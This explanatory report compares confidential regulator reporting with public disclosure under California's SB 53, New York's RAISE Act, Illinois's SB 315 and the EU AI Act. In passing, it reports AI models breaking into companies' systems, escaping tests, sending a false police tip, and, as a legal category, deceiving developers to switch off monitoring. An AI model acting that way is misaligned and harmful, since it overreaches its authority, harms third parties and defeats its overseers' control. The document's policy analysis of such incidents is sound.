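# Confidential reporting to regulators versus public disclosure in AI incident laws

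## What is the choice between telling a regulator and telling the public?

An AI incident law requires companies that build advanced artificial intelligence to notify a public authority when one of their systems causes serious harm or behaves in a way that sharply raises the risk of it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have such laws, although those in New York and Illinois don't take effect until January 1, 2027. An *incident report* is anything a developer must or may send to an authority after an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Under all four laws, these reports go to a government office and mostly remain confidential.

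Legislators and regulators in other fields have chosen public disclosure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets, requires a public company to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material to investors. The company must describe the attack's nature, timing, scope and likely effect on its finances. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad requirement in US law for AI developers to publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour, such as deceiving testers, before it has done concrete harm.

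### Why laws require incident reports

Governments ask for these reports because they cannot see most of what happens inside an AI company. Officials can read the documents a developer publishes and test a model once it is on sale, but records of what the model did on the company's own network are kept on the company's servers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt and colleagues) argued that policymakers who received this information could design better-targeted rules, and that developers could manage their own risks better if they shared it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) says that a legislature without this information may lock in rules that do not work if it acts early, and may leave people exposed to serious risks if it waits for proof.

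The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, rests on the same reasoning. It states that timely reports let the government monitor, assess and respond when a model develops capabilities that may threaten the public. It also states that some developers' voluntary disclosures had been inconsistent and insufficient, and so it makes reporting compulsory.

Individuals and companies commonly name legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their top reasons for not reporting, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviewed nine safety-critical industries. Even a legal duty to report may not overcome this reluctance. When the US road-safety regulator left it unclear which defect documents car makers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed and sent confusing answers.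 One later recalled its vehicles for the same fault the regulator had identified. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, according to research by Kesari (2023) that Wei and Heim cite.

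AI companies have shown some of the same reluctance. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. It disclosed this only when a newspaper asked for comment, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

*Underreporting* is the gap between the events that meet a reporting rule and the reports that companies file. It is hard to measure, because an unreported event may leave no trace outside the organisation where it happened. One of the better estimates comes from aviation, where about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's databases. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. An AI regulator that has a single channel and receives few reports cannot easily tell whether few incidents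 happened or companies did not report them.

Much useful information also comes from events that cause no harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a model that gets out of its test environment and reaches a hospital's network before an engineer cuts the connection. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, but if the proportions are similar, a law that covers only deaths and injuries will miss most warnings.

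Organizations already disagree about whether the law should cover near misses. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, holds that voluntary channels are generally better suited to them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, argues that reporting them should be mandatory.

### Four choices inside "confidential or public"

The choice between confidential and public reporting involves several decisions. Whoever designs a reporting law has to settle who receives the report, how soon it must arrive, how much it must contain and what anyone publishes afterwards.

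Incident reports don't always go to a regulator. US pilots can report a dangerous close call to NASA, which runs a reporting system for the aviation regulator and has no power to punish an airline. All 50 US states require companies that leak certain personal data to notify the people affected, but companies must also notify a regulator only in some cases. In Illinois, AI incident reports will go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. A company may well write a different report for an office that can take it to court than for one that can't, even if neither report is made public.

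California allows 15 days from discovery to report an incident, and New York will allow 72 hours. These deadlines don't make companies discover incidents sooner. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before any reporting period would have started.

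Reports can range from a few lines to a full investigation. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. In October 2026, three US federal agencies issued much more demanding voluntary guidance, which calls on developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the AI system did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. Wei and Heim suggest that for severe incidents, a short early notice that the company later amends would let officials decide whether to step in while the investigation continues.

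The last choice is whether to publish, which is usually what people have in mind when they call a system confidential. An SEC disclosure is both the report and the publication. The three state laws instead provide for *aggregated publication*, a yearly summary in which the authority covers many reports without naming the companies. A *de-identified report* falls between these two, as a published account of a single event that doesn't name the people and organisations involved. All three states also have a *public records exemption*, a clause that stops citizens and journalists from obtaining a document through freedom-of-information law. Without one, a report held by a state office could be open to anyone who asked for it.

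A law can combine these settings in many ways. One law could require a full account within a day, keep it confidential for a year and then have it published without names. Another could require a two-line public notice immediately but never release the technical record. Both systems would be partly confidential, but the public would learn quite different things from them.

### The laws and their dates

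Mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI is recent. A July 2025 survey by Wei and Heim found that only the EU and China had adopted it. The Chinese rule requires AI services to report illegal content to the government. The American laws followed within a year.

- **August 2025.** The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk, must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.
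- **January 1, 2026.** SB 53 takes effect in California, a date that Cal OES (2025), the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, gives in its list of the year's bills. The governor had signed it on September 29, 2025. Cal OES receives the reports.
- **August 2026.** The European Commission gains the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models, a year after they began.
- **January 1, 2027.** New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect. The governor signed a first version on December 19, 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, and the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk (2026), another law firm.
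- **January 1, 2027.** Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives July 6, 2026 as the date of signature. Its rules on published safety frameworks and outside audits wait until January 2028.

The state laws apply to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models. The statutes define these models by the computing power used to train them. New York and Illinois borrowed much of California's design. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, since developers of such models will operate in all three states.

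Congress has passed no equivalent law. In October 2026 a White House task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it assigned a senior defence official to design a process for reporting them to federal officials.

### The case for each

Part of the disagreement comes from the two uses of an incident report. Officials and engineers can learn from it to prevent the same failure from happening again, or they can use it to hold someone responsible. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both purposes, because the purposes tend to call for opposite designs. For example, a scheme that invites companies to volunteer their mistakes will receive few reports if it fines companies for what they disclose.

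The first argument for confidentiality is that it makes companies more candid. A useful report sets out what failed, when the company noticed, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, and Hoefer points out that the same facts would be valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. A company that expects its report to be published may therefore say as little as the law permits. The second argument is that confidentiality makes reporting faster, because a developer that does not have to prepare for press coverage can send a rough account on the second day and correct it later. The third is that confidentiality protects sensitive information. A report may reveal how a company trains its models or how someone got past its defences, and a published description of an unrepaired weakness could help the next attacker. The California Legislature gave this kind of reason for its public records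 exemption, writing that disclosure "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposed a voluntary national reporting hub on similar grounds, offering confidentiality to encourage companies to report.

These claims are stronger for some kinds of report than for others. Wei and Heim separate information about security weaknesses, which is risky to share, from information about safety hazards, which others need in order to learn. A public records exemption also addresses only some of a company's fears. In California, the attorney general may pass incident reports to other parts of government and is also the official who sues developers for breaking the law. Nor does the exemption determine whether a private plaintiff can obtain a report through the courts, which Wei and Heim list among the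 points policymakers should consider settling in advance.

The case for publishing incident reports starts with accountability. If only the regulator reads a report, only the regulator can act on it, and nobody outside can judge whether it acted well. Wei and Heim note that an agency may also avoid soliciting reports that would reflect poorly on its own work. Publication lets independent researchers check a company's explanation of its own failure, and it warns other developers who may have the same fault, as well as organisations whose systems a misbehaving model might attack next. The last argument is that legislators respond to events that voters have heard of. Merken and Scarcella date the debate in Congress over stronger controls to July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. GovAI found that the public learned of that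 incident and others like it from independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers themselves and the companies that the agents had breached. The California Legislature accepted part of the case for publicity in the same act that closed incident reports to the public, declaring that "greater transparency can also advance accountability, competition, and public trust".

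## What must developers report in California, New York and Illinois, and who may read it?

California, New York and Illinois define the reportable event in the same words. Their laws call it a *critical safety incident*, and it comes in four categories. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the act as signed, has them in this order:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model.)
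2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a crime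 such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

### What the definition leaves out

The first three categories all require actual harm, but in different amounts. A single injury is enough if the developer has lost control of the model. The second category seems to require harm to about 50 people or about $1 billion in damage, although a lawyer could argue that a smaller harm counts if the underlying risk was large enough.

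This leaves some serious events outside the reporting duty. In all three states, developers need not report the theft of a model's weights if nobody is injured, even if the thief can now run the model without its safeguards. They also need not report an attack on a company's network that a criminal directs a model to carry out. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research organisation, points out that the cyberattack clause covers only attacks the model carries out without human direction. LawAI also criticises the "single incident" requirement, because a model could contribute to hundreds of deaths in separate events without meeting the threshold in any of them.

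Near misses can qualify only under the fourth category, which is narrow. The model must have deceived the developer, so it is not enough for a model to leave its test environment through an unsecured connection without hiding anything, or to lie to a customer, an outside tester or another company's server. The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, which excludes lying about whether a coding task was finished.

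The exclusion for evaluations is harder to apply. If a company designs a test to see whether its model will secretly switch off a monitor, and the model does so, the company has nothing to report. But if the model deceives its developer during a test of hacking skill, the exclusion does not obviously apply, because the test was not designed to elicit deception.

Even then, the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", so the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion applies again. None of the three laws defines "materially increased", and the developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies. Two companies could observe the same behaviour and only one might report it, in which case the state might never hear from the other. The model escapes of 2026 were the first real test of this wording.

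### Where the report goes, and how quickly

In California, developers report to Cal OES. Earlier drafts of the bill would have sent reports to the attorney general, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amendment that produced the final RAISE Act, requires developers to report to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires them to report directly to both the attorney general and the emergency management agency.

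In all three states, members of the public may also report incidents. Officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

The states' reporting deadlines also run from different moments. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a word the act does not define. New York's 72 hours run either from a determination that an incident has occurred or from the moment the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The act does not make clear which moment counts when the two fall days apart. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test, which makes it harder for a company to gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

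All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Developers send this notice to an authority appropriate to the incident, such as a police force or public safety agency. They need not send it to the office that handles ordinary incident reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
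| Recipient | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
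| Who may receive a copy | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | General Assembly, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| First yearly summary | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

The required contents barely differ, since the forms in New York and Illinois must cover the same four items as California's. None of the three states requires the developer to name the people or organisations harmed, explain the cause or describe what it has done to prevent a repeat. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report but doesn't have to. A company could therefore comply fully with a few sentences written before its engineers understood what had gone wrong. Singer and colleagues list things California still has to do, including getting the government enough information on serious incidents.

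### Fines, and how anyone would know

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's attorney general may sue to collect them. The attorneys general of New York and Illinois also enforce these fines, but their states allow up to $3 million for later violations. Both states expressly rule out private lawsuits for breaches of the act. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, and it would barely affect the largest AI companies. A developer can also be fined for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

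The fines apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must report too, but none of the three laws sets a fine for those that don't. In January 2026 LawAI could name only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI met the revenue test. By that count, xAI had to report in California but faced no fine under SB 53 if it didn't. More companies have probably met both the definition of a frontier developer and the revenue test since then.

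An attorney general also has to find out that a company failed to report, most likely from an employee. SB 53 protects employees who tell the authorities about a violation, including, according to LawAI, anyone with reasonable cause to believe that their employer did not report an incident. Companies therefore have a reason to tell their staff when they have filed a report, so that nobody goes to the attorney general by mistake. But the state fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, although the employee can also sue for damages.

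The whistleblower part of SB 53 has a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes theft of model weights that damages only property. This definition helps determine which employees are protected when they warn about catastrophic risks, even if their employer has broken no law, but it does not add to what the company must report. Illinois protects employees similarly but uses the narrower definition throughout. New York's act has no whistleblower section, though LawAI notes that the state's general law already protects workers who warn of significant harm to even one person.

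A developer may also be able to replace state reports with federal ones. In all three states, officials can recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer that declares it will follow the federal scheme then counts as complying with the state's reporting rules. California does not require the federal scheme to send anything to the state, so Cal OES could stop learning of incidents. New York requires developers to send its office a copy of each federal report when they file it. Illinois does not require copies, but *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that Illinois accepts only a federal scheme that also requires independent audits.

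### Who may read an incident report

Under section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, a public records exemption covers critical safety incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and reports from whistleblowers.

The exemption has no end date, and it covers reports that contain nothing sensitive as well as those that describe an unrepaired security hole. California's constitution requires legislators to state which interest they are protecting when they limit access to government records. For this exemption, they cited public safety and did not argue that confidentiality would make companies more candid.

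SB 53 sets a different rule for the documents it makes companies publish, such as their safety frameworks. A developer may black out passages to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The legislature could have applied this rule to incident reports but chose to exempt them entirely. Under the act, a developer may still publish its own account of an incident.

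Cal OES or the attorney general may send a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Section 22757.13 doesn't require them to share a report with anyone, and it doesn't list other AI developers, the organisations a model has attacked, or foreign governments as possible recipients. If a report showed that a model had found a way into a widely used database, the section wouldn't require Cal OES to warn the people who run that database.

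Illinois copied this list of recipients and the duty to "strongly consider" the same risks. Its exemption from the state's Freedom of Information Act also covers auditors' working papers and unredacted audit reports held by the state.

New York's law favours sharing within government more strongly. Its office may send a report to "other governmental entities". The act does not define this phrase, which could include agencies in other states and perhaps abroad. The law suggests that officials consider the incident's severity, any continuing danger and the need to coordinate with other agencies. They must consider sending the report to the attorney general. They "may" consider trade secrets and the developer's cybersecurity, whereas officials in California and Illinois must.

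New York also explicitly keeps a report exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law after the office passes it to another government body. California and Illinois have no separate clause on this. State exemptions don't bind federal agencies, so a request for a copy held by one would fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exceptions for confidential business information.

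### The quarterly summaries of internal risk

Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. These assessments cover what a model might do inside the company, for example while writing code or running experiments, possibly before the public has heard of it. Officials can learn of a danger from the summaries before any incident has occurred, which is not possible with reports in three of the four incident categories.

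They are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California, the developer can choose an alternative schedule itself and inform Cal OES in writing. New York's office must agree to any alternative, and Illinois law also provides for its agency's agreement.

Access to these summaries is more restricted than access to most incident reports. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit them to staff with a specific need to know, and Illinois has the same rule for both of its recipients. New York requires "reasonable" precautions and limits access to authorised staff. In all three states, the restriction applies to "any reports related to internal use", so it may also cover an incident report that the developer has marked as involving internal use. Fewer officials might then read about these incidents, which outsiders are also the least likely to notice.

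New York's exemption for the summaries refers to internal-risk reports made under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. California's nearly identical exemption cites the correct section. A court would probably read New York's clause as its drafters intended, but a journalist seeking one of these summaries could argue that the exemption doesn't cover it.

### The yearly summary

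Each year, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report, with the first due on January 1, 2027. The report must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, and anything that another law forbids Cal OES to disclose.

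Section 22757.13 does not expressly require Cal OES to publish this report, but the public records exemption does not cover it. The state's register of required reports has an entry titled *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, with a column for a link to each year's report. California's attorney general must produce a separate yearly summary of whistleblower reports, starting on the same date and under similar limits.

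In New York and Illinois, officials must also include in their summaries any changes to the law they recommend. New York's summaries go to the governor, legislative leaders and senior members of two technology committees. Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois version as a public report. The first is due on January 1, 2029, so Illinois might receive an incident report in the law's first week and not mention it in a yearly summary for almost two years.

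Cal OES will have to decide how much detail "anonymized and aggregated" allows, and how informative the summaries are will largely depend on that decision. A count of incidents would fit that wording, and a table sorting incidents by category and by whether they involved internal use might too. Because there are so few frontier developers, even a short description of an event could identify the company, which gives officials a reason to include less detail.

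The RAISE Act authorises New York's office to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" where these would promote safety and transparency, such as information about what follows a critical safety incident. New York might therefore be able to publish more by regulation, although its exemption for the original reports would remain unless the legislature changed it. The California and Illinois acts have no matching clause.

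### California's plan to widen the definition

On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the hacking incidents of 2026 with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order directed the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and recommend possible amendments to the state's AI safety laws by November 16. On incident reporting, the agency had to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported.

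The order did not change the definition, because only the Legislature can do that. But the governor's request for this amendment suggests he was not confident that the existing wording covered those events. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session. Newsom had vetoed a tougher AI safety bill two years earlier.

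The governor released the recommendations on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. On reporting, its list of proposals contains only the phrase "Expand safety incident reporting". A shutdown power would give officials a way to act on an urgent report. LawAI points out that Cal OES currently has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless the company has broken the law.

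None of the listed proposals mentions the public records exemption. If the Legislature widened the definition and kept the exemption, Cal OES would learn of escapes that injured nobody, but the public would still have no right to see the reports.

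## What must developers report under the EU AI Act, and who may read it?

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to *high-risk systems*, AI products whose mistakes could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives the examples of software that sorts job applications, scores people's credit or helps run a surgical robot. Companies that provide these systems report to *market surveillance authorities*, the national bodies that enforce product rules in each member state.

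Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three US state laws.

A model is the trained network itself, and a system is a product built around one, so a company that makes both may have both reporting duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, now requires a company that makes both the model and the high-risk system to send both kinds of report to the AI Office. The AI Office must promptly forward information about the system to the national authority where the provider or its legal representative is based. Some systems stay under national supervision, including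 those in critical infrastructure, in the courts and in products with their own EU safety laws.

### What counts as a serious incident

Both duties use the term *serious incident*. Under Article 3(49), this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four outcomes:

1. Someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health.
2. Critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption.
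3. Someone breaches obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights.
4. Property or the environment suffers serious harm.

A single death is enough to meet the European definition, whereas much of the American definition depends on catastrophic risk. The European definition also covers discrimination, which the state laws leave out. But one of the four outcomes must already have occurred, so a near miss does not qualify. The Act also has no equivalent of the American category for models that deceive their developers. If a model secretly disabled its own monitoring and engineers stopped it in time, the company might have to report this to California but not to the AI Office.

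The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, and companies have complained that this makes it hard to plan. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* is meant to clarify them. It treats a malfunction as an indirect cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it, for example when software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. A breach of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale, as when a recruitment system rejects candidates because of their ethnicity.

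Other thresholds in the draft are high. A disruption is irreversible if, for instance, it destroys records that nobody can reliably reconstruct or disables a substation that would take years to replace. A power cut that engineers fix within a day would therefore probably not count as irreversible, however many homes it affected. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A damaged machine would meet that test more easily than a hacked server that its owner restores from a backup.

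The draft does not define these terms for general-purpose models. It states that Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, although Article 55 uses the term for models. Providers of models must consult separate Commission guidelines and the Code of Practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance.

### Deadlines and contents

A provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that a causal link is reasonably likely. It must also meet a final deadline that depends on the type of harm. Under *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this deadline runs from the day the provider, or in some cases the *deployer* (the organisation using the system), becomes aware of the incident.

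Article 55 doesn't set a reporting deadline in days, so the deadlines for general-purpose models come from the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved in an incident.

| Type of harm | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
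| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

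The Code's five-day category matters for the events of 2026 because Article 3(49) does not mention cyberattacks. Under the Act alone, a company whose model broke into someone's computers would have to establish which of the four harms had resulted before it knew whether it had to report.

Both sets of rules accept an incomplete first report. Under the Code, that first report covers:

- when the incident began and ended;
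- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved and the evidence of its involvement;
- what the company has done or plans to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. By then it must have reported a root-cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns it has noticed, such as near misses. It must keep its records for at least five years. California does not require any of this follow-up.

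Article 73 also requires the provider, after reporting an incident, to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a recall.

The reporting duties are narrower for some high-risk systems. Under Article 73, the provider of an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, must report only breaches of fundamental rights. The EU's medical device law has its own rules for reporting injuries to patients. Similar limits apply in sectors such as energy and finance where equivalent duties already exist.

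### A code that binds only its signatories

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's analysis, describes the Code's incident chapter as a commitment to track, document, report and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life. The commitment applies only to companies that signed. OpenAI did so in 2025, while Meta announced that July that it would not. A company outside the Code still owes the duty in Article 55, but no fixed deadline or list of contents applies to it. It would have to persuade the AI Office that its own timing met the standard of "without undue delay".

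The Code also tries to make companies less reluctant to report by having its signatories recognise that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that this statement helps when an event is ambiguous, because a company could otherwise look guilty simply by filing. The statement gives no immunity, and the AI Office can still investigate what a company reports.

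The Code does not require signatories to report each near miss. However, Hennis points out that they must reassess their safety frameworks when near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. They may also have to update the report they keep on the model. Signatories therefore need to collect information about near misses, and the AI Office may see some of it in other documents.

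Fines can be far larger than in the United States. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) says providers of high-risk systems that fail to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 101 sets the same maximum for providers of general-purpose models. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

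### When the duties begin

The reporting duty for general-purpose models was already in force when the Omnibus passed, and the Omnibus did not change it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to read the amendments as a broad pause. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to August 24, 2026, three weeks after the office gained its enforcement powers.

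The original *EU AI Act* set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 73. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Omnibus took effect on July 27, six days earlier. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter and the Omnibus did not change its date, so it has formally applied since August.

But the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, probably no provider will owe a report. In practice, the duty will probably begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety laws.

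The amended Act covers high-risk systems already on the market when the rules for them start to apply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private employer could buy a hiring tool in 2026 and use it for years without its provider having to report serious incidents under Article 73.

The Commission's guidance is also late. The Act required it by August 2, 2025, but *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) announced a draft on September 26 and invited comments until November 7. The draft has blanks where examples should go. The Commission still listed the guidance as under preparation when it proposed the Omnibus, and it does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. The duty has little practical effect before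 December 2027, so the delay has probably not affected providers much so far.

### Who may read a report

More officials may see a European report than a Californian one. A national authority that receives an Article 73 report must immediately notify the Commission, whether or not it has taken any action itself. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights, such as equality commissions. Under the Omnibus, these bodies can obtain from the authority any documents they need for their work. The AI Board, which represents the member states, may review how incident reporting is working.

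Article 78 governs confidentiality. It binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act, and it has applied since August 2025. They must handle what they learn in a way that protects:

- intellectual property, trade secrets and source code;
- inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

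Authorities may request only the data they strictly need. They must also secure it and delete it when they no longer need it.

Article 78 protects certain kinds of information and interests, regardless of the document involved, whereas the American exemptions cover whole incident reports. An official could arguably confirm that a company had reported an incident, and describe the incident in general terms, without revealing a trade secret. The official could also decline to do so because publicity might harm an investigation.

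Article 78 leaves authorities within the EU free to exchange information and circulate warnings, including across borders. Under the same article, if disclosing information about certain systems used by police, border or asylum authorities would endanger public or national security, an authority that received the information in confidence must first consult the authority that supplied it and the organisation using the system.

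Sharing outside the EU is subject to more conditions. The Commission and member states may give confidential information to a foreign regulator if this is necessary, consistent with international and trade agreements, and covered by a confidentiality arrangement with that country that guarantees adequate protection. Article 78 does not require them to share it. If a European developer's model attacked a hospital in a country with no such arrangement, the Commission could still send a warning, but it would have no clear basis in Article 78 for sharing the confidential details.

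### What the Commission may announce

The Act does not require anyone to publish incident reports, nor does it require officials to write a yearly summary, as California, New York and Illinois do. The Commission's draft guidance lists transparency and public trust among the purposes of reporting, but the duties it explains would serve those purposes only if an authority chose to release information to the public.

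The Commission can choose to disclose information about incident reports. In September 2026 its spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after the company's agents took over a German wiki. According to Hennis, the Commission did not disclose when the report had arrived or which article it came under. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had reported promptly, or whether the Commission thought the company had been obliged to report. In November a spokesperson said the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, including how many had happened and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

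EU product law requires national market surveillance authorities to publish any information they consider relevant to protecting users, while respecting commercial secrecy. The Omnibus extends this rule to the AI Office for the AI systems it supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model. The office must also publish its decisions when it finds that such a system breaks the rules or when it accepts a company's binding commitments, naming the company and stating any penalty. An incident could become public through such a decision, but only if the office opened a case and reached a decision, perhaps long after the event.

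A journalist could also ask for the report itself. EU citizens and residents have a general right to request documents that the Commission holds, including those it receives from companies. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours release. Unlike in the three US states, a journalist could therefore obtain the report this way in principle. However, the Court of Justice has allowed the Commission to presume that whole categories of investigation files are confidential, and a request for a recent incident report would probably fail.

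### Are incidents in internal testing covered?

Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether a provider must report an incident that happens before a model's release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the model or system is placed on the market or put into service. The question arose in a real case with the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal evaluation at OpenAI.

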